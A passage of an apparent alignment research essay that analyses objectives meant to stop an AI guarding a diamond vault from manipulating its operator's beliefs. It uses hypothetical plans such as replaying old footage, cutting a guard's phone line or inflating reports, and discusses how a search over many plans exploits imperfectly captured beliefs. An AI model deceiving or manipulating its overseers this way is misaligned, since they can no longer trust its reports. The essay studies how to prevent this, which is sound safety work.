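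Suppose that dust has settled on the camera and the operator's screen shows only a grey blur. The AI could replace the blur with an old recording of the diamond. The default action is to leave everything alone. The operator starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the diamond is safe, and the blur doesn't change them. A clear picture of the diamond multiplies the odds by 25. A telephone call from a guard who has noticed the recording divides them by 100. The operator can't understand the AI's list of commands, so reading it doesn't change the odds.

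| Belief, if the AI plays the recording | Evidence given to *f* | Odds | Probability that the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| If shown | Clear picture, list of commands | 4 × 25 = 100 | 99% |
| Actual | Clear picture, guard's call | 4 × 25 ÷ 100 = 1 | 50% |
| Default | Blur, no call | 4 | 80% |

The function and the operator are the same in each row, and only the evidence differs.

Whether the AI has a reason to mislead the operator depends on the choice of evidence. Suppose the operator gives the AI 10 points multiplied by their probability that the diamond is safe, and the AI gets 1 more point if a sensor detects that it has locked the doors. The AI has time to lock the doors or play the recording, but not both. If it plays the recording, it can also cut the guard's telephone line.

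| Plan | Scored with belief if shown | Scored with actual belief | Scored with default belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Play the recording | 9.9 | 5 | 8 |
| Play the recording and cut the line | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8 |

Locking the doors is the best plan only in the last column. Scoring with the actual belief is ordinary training, and it gives the AI a reason both to cut the line and to play the recording. Scoring with the belief if shown is probably the easier mistake to make, because a human simulator normally takes the footage the plan would produce and returns that belief. Farquhar and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the inserted value not depend on anything downstream of the action.

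The predictor could supply much of the right input, since it can forecast the footage for any series of actions, including the default. But it was built to forecast camera footage, so designers would have to work out separately who would have phoned.

### Evidence that a network could work this way

Experiments on stories offer some support for the idea of running one function on different evidence. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave language models stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When they changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about what Carol thinks in 99 percent of cases. A larger Qwen model and Mistral-7B did about the same. The researchers changed only the text, not the activations, so the result doesn't locate the function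 inside the network. It does show that these models can work out what the same person would believe after seeing something else, at least when the story says exactly what that person saw.

There is also a reason to expect a network to keep the operator apart from the vault. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied networks that predict the behaviour of two agents reacting to each other. They proved that an observer who sees everything the agents exchange can track each agent separately and lose nothing, provided that the agents' hidden states were unrelated at the start. This takes much less room. If the operator can be in three states, the vault can be in five, and the vault can send two signals, then tracking them jointly takes up to

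3 × 5 × 2 − 1 = 29 numbers,

while tracking them separately takes

3 + 5 × 2 − 2 = 11.

The trained networks used separate parts of their activations for the two agents. Replacing one agent's part with the same part from a different sequence moved the network's predictions about 98 percent of the way to those that fit the replacement.

This is encouraging for the requirement that designers can change the operator's belief without moving the diamond. But the agents were simple automata with no opinions, and the network tracked its own uncertainty about their states. That would be a belief variable only if the state were the operator's opinion. Some of the processes were also hard to edit in this way. And the separation can fail when the observer sees only a simplified version of the exchange, as an AI would if it missed the guard's telephone call.

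### A value with nowhere to go

One weakness of the argument for identity is that it gives a value for the operator's belief without showing where to put it in a neural network. In the recording example, the score has an explicit term for that belief, so designers can set it to any number. A neural network's forecast has no such labelled term. If the simulator exists only in the reporter, designers can run it on the default evidence and get an answer of 80 percent, but the predictor may have nothing that corresponds to this number.

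Christiano and colleagues think a reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people if the two are trained together. But they also imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences, and that could still predict quite well what a particular person would say. Such an AI might forecast the operator's payments without a belief variable, in which case designers would have nothing to hold at its default.

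Designers could build the missing term themselves by replacing the operator's payments with a formula that uses the simulated belief. They would then need to know every way that belief affects the reward, for example by influencing whether the operator sends a guard to check the vault. Working out such consequences is a large part of what the predictor is for.

Even when a network represents the relevant belief, designers may find the representation at a point where it does not affect the output. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports this in a model that makes recommendations. Researchers could still read one of the model's beliefs in its upper layers, but changing the belief there did not steer the recommendation.

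### Nothing stored between questions

Another objection is that if a model works out a person's belief by a procedure, it may not store a belief that designers could set. Steele and colleagues looked for a stored belief using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small part of the activations that controls which colour the model gives when asked what Anna thinks. But swapping the same part changed answers about the real cup almost as strongly, with 87 to 95 percent of the effect across three models. A different part, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers from Anna's belief or from reality. Removing the part that selects Anna's belief reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on questions about her belief from 96 percent to zero.

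So one part holds a colour but doesn't mark whose view it belongs to, and a separate part, which holds no colour, selects whose view to use. If the vault AI works like this, writing "gone" into the first part could make the AI itself treat the diamond as gone, depending on what it was working out at the time. To avoid this, designers would have to make the change only while the AI was consulting the operator's belief.

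This seems solvable in principle, because designers could replace the procedure's result every time it runs, or change the record of what the operator saw beforehand. In practice, they would have trouble telling when it runs, because no question about the operator marks the moment the way the questions about Anna did.

### Preferences and trust

The argument also covers only beliefs. If an AI persuades the operator that diamonds aren't worth guarding, *f* and its results don't change. A similar function could map a person's experiences to their preferences, but there is no obvious reason why training a reporter on questions about the vault would produce it. The human simulator is therefore a poor candidate for the variable in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment.

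Beliefs raise a related problem, because the AI may be able to change the function itself. Suppose it spends a week reassuring the operator about its record, and the operator's starting odds rise from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1. Designers who now run an up-to-date simulator on the default evidence, the blur, get 90 percent instead of 80 percent. The score for the operator's belief rises from 8 points to 9, so the week of reassurance has paid off even though the designers used the right footage. They need the default version of the operator as well as the default evidence:

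*B*_ā = *f*_ā(*o*_ā).

Here *f*_ā is how the operator would interpret evidence if the AI had taken the default action all week. A simulator fitted to the operator's recent answers would not provide *f*_ā, because those answers already reflect the AI's reassurance.

### A typical person or this one

A simulator may also model the wrong person's beliefs. In discussing manipulation, Christiano and colleagues want to keep the person who judges a possible future separate from the people living in it, because otherwise an AI could get a better judgment by making those people easier to please. The reporter's simulator would naturally model the judge, while an objective against manipulation needs the belief of someone in the situation, such as the operator on duty. In the simplest version of the vault, the judge and the operator are the same person, which makes the two problems look more alike than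 they might be elsewhere.

Language models' summaries of their users also seem fairly generic. Holmov and colleagues found that a typical user's summary pointed in nearly the same direction as the average over all users (cosine similarity of about 0.9), and that only about a fifth of the summary was specific to the user. They call the average the "default user", a term unrelated to a default action.

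The summary also combines user attributes that designers would want to separate. The direction for trusting AI was almost the same as the direction for having harmless intentions. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the model towards representing the user as harmless lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 62 percent. Designers who tried to change only the user's represented trust in the AI might therefore also make the model more likely to help with harmful requests.

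A generic value isn't always harmful. Suppose tonight's operator is unusually anxious and starts with even odds, so the true default belief is 50 percent rather than the typical operator's 80 percent. In the example with the recording, designers who inserted 80 percent would score each plan 3 points too high, and locking the doors would still be best. The greater danger is that the AI represents the typical operator and tonight's operator separately, and that designers hold only the typical operator's belief at its default.

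### When the designers find most of the belief

The last column of the table may be the hardest requirement to meet, and a second invented example shows why. Suppose that misleading plans differ in how much they would raise the AI's forecast of the operator's payment, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. All of this variation comes from what the plans would do to the operator's belief. Designers find a variable that accounts for 91 percent of the variance and hold it at its default value. The remaining 9 percent has a standard deviation of

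√0.09 = 0.3 points.

This remainder could come from a second copy of the belief, or from a related belief such as the operator's trust in the camera.

Locking the doors still earns 1 point, which the AI gives up if it carries out a misleading plan. The objective appears to have worked on typical misleading plans, which now gain nothing through the operator's belief. But the AI searches for the best plan, and the remainder is now the only part of the operator's belief that can affect the score. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the results depend on how many misleading plans the AI considers.

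| Misleading plans considered | Expected gain from the best one, nothing held | Expected gain, found variable held | Chance that one beats locking the doors, found variable held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 99% |

The variable is equally accurate in every row. It protects the operator from an AI that considers 100 plans but not from one that considers 10,000.

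The highest-scoring plan would probably differ from the ones that worried the designers. Playing an old recording mostly changes the part of the belief that the designers hold fixed, so it scores low. A plan that leaves the screen alone and makes the nightly reports sound slightly more confident could score higher, if the operator then stops sending anyone to check the camera. Designers who tested the variable on ordinary plans would have seen few cases like this.

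Capturing slightly more of the belief would greatly reduce the risk. If the designers' variable accounted for 96 percent of the variance, the remainder would have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the chance in the last row would fall from 99 to about 0.3 percent. The AI would have to consider about 2.4 million plans for a misleading one to have an even chance of winning. So the variable doesn't need to capture the whole belief if the AI's search is limited. How much it can leave out depends on how many plans the AI considers and how much the AI can earn honestly.

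The problem could be worse than this example suggests, because training may favour networks in which the remainder is larger or, as with the Alignment Research Center's obfuscated simulator, harder to read.

Statisticians have a similar problem in mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* warns that the method requires measuring the intermediate variable accurately, and that surveys measure attitudes and beliefs only indirectly. In simulations for the medical methods paper *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, random error in the intermediate variable made conventional methods underestimate the effect that passed through it. The missing part then looks like a direct effect of the treatment. For the vault AI, some of the benefit of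 misleading the operator would look like a benefit of guarding the diamond, and a path-specific objective would reward it.

A model can predict a person's behavior with little use of the person's beliefs, even when researchers give those beliefs their own labelled entries. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where a person is going, with an entry for whether the person believes each place is open. Changing the entry for the person's destination to "closed" reliably lowered the probability the model gave that destination, but only by about 0.02 on average when the model had seen the first quarter of the person's route, and by less when it had seen half. The route is itself evidence of the destination, so the model could keep predicting the same place after the researchers changed the belief entry.
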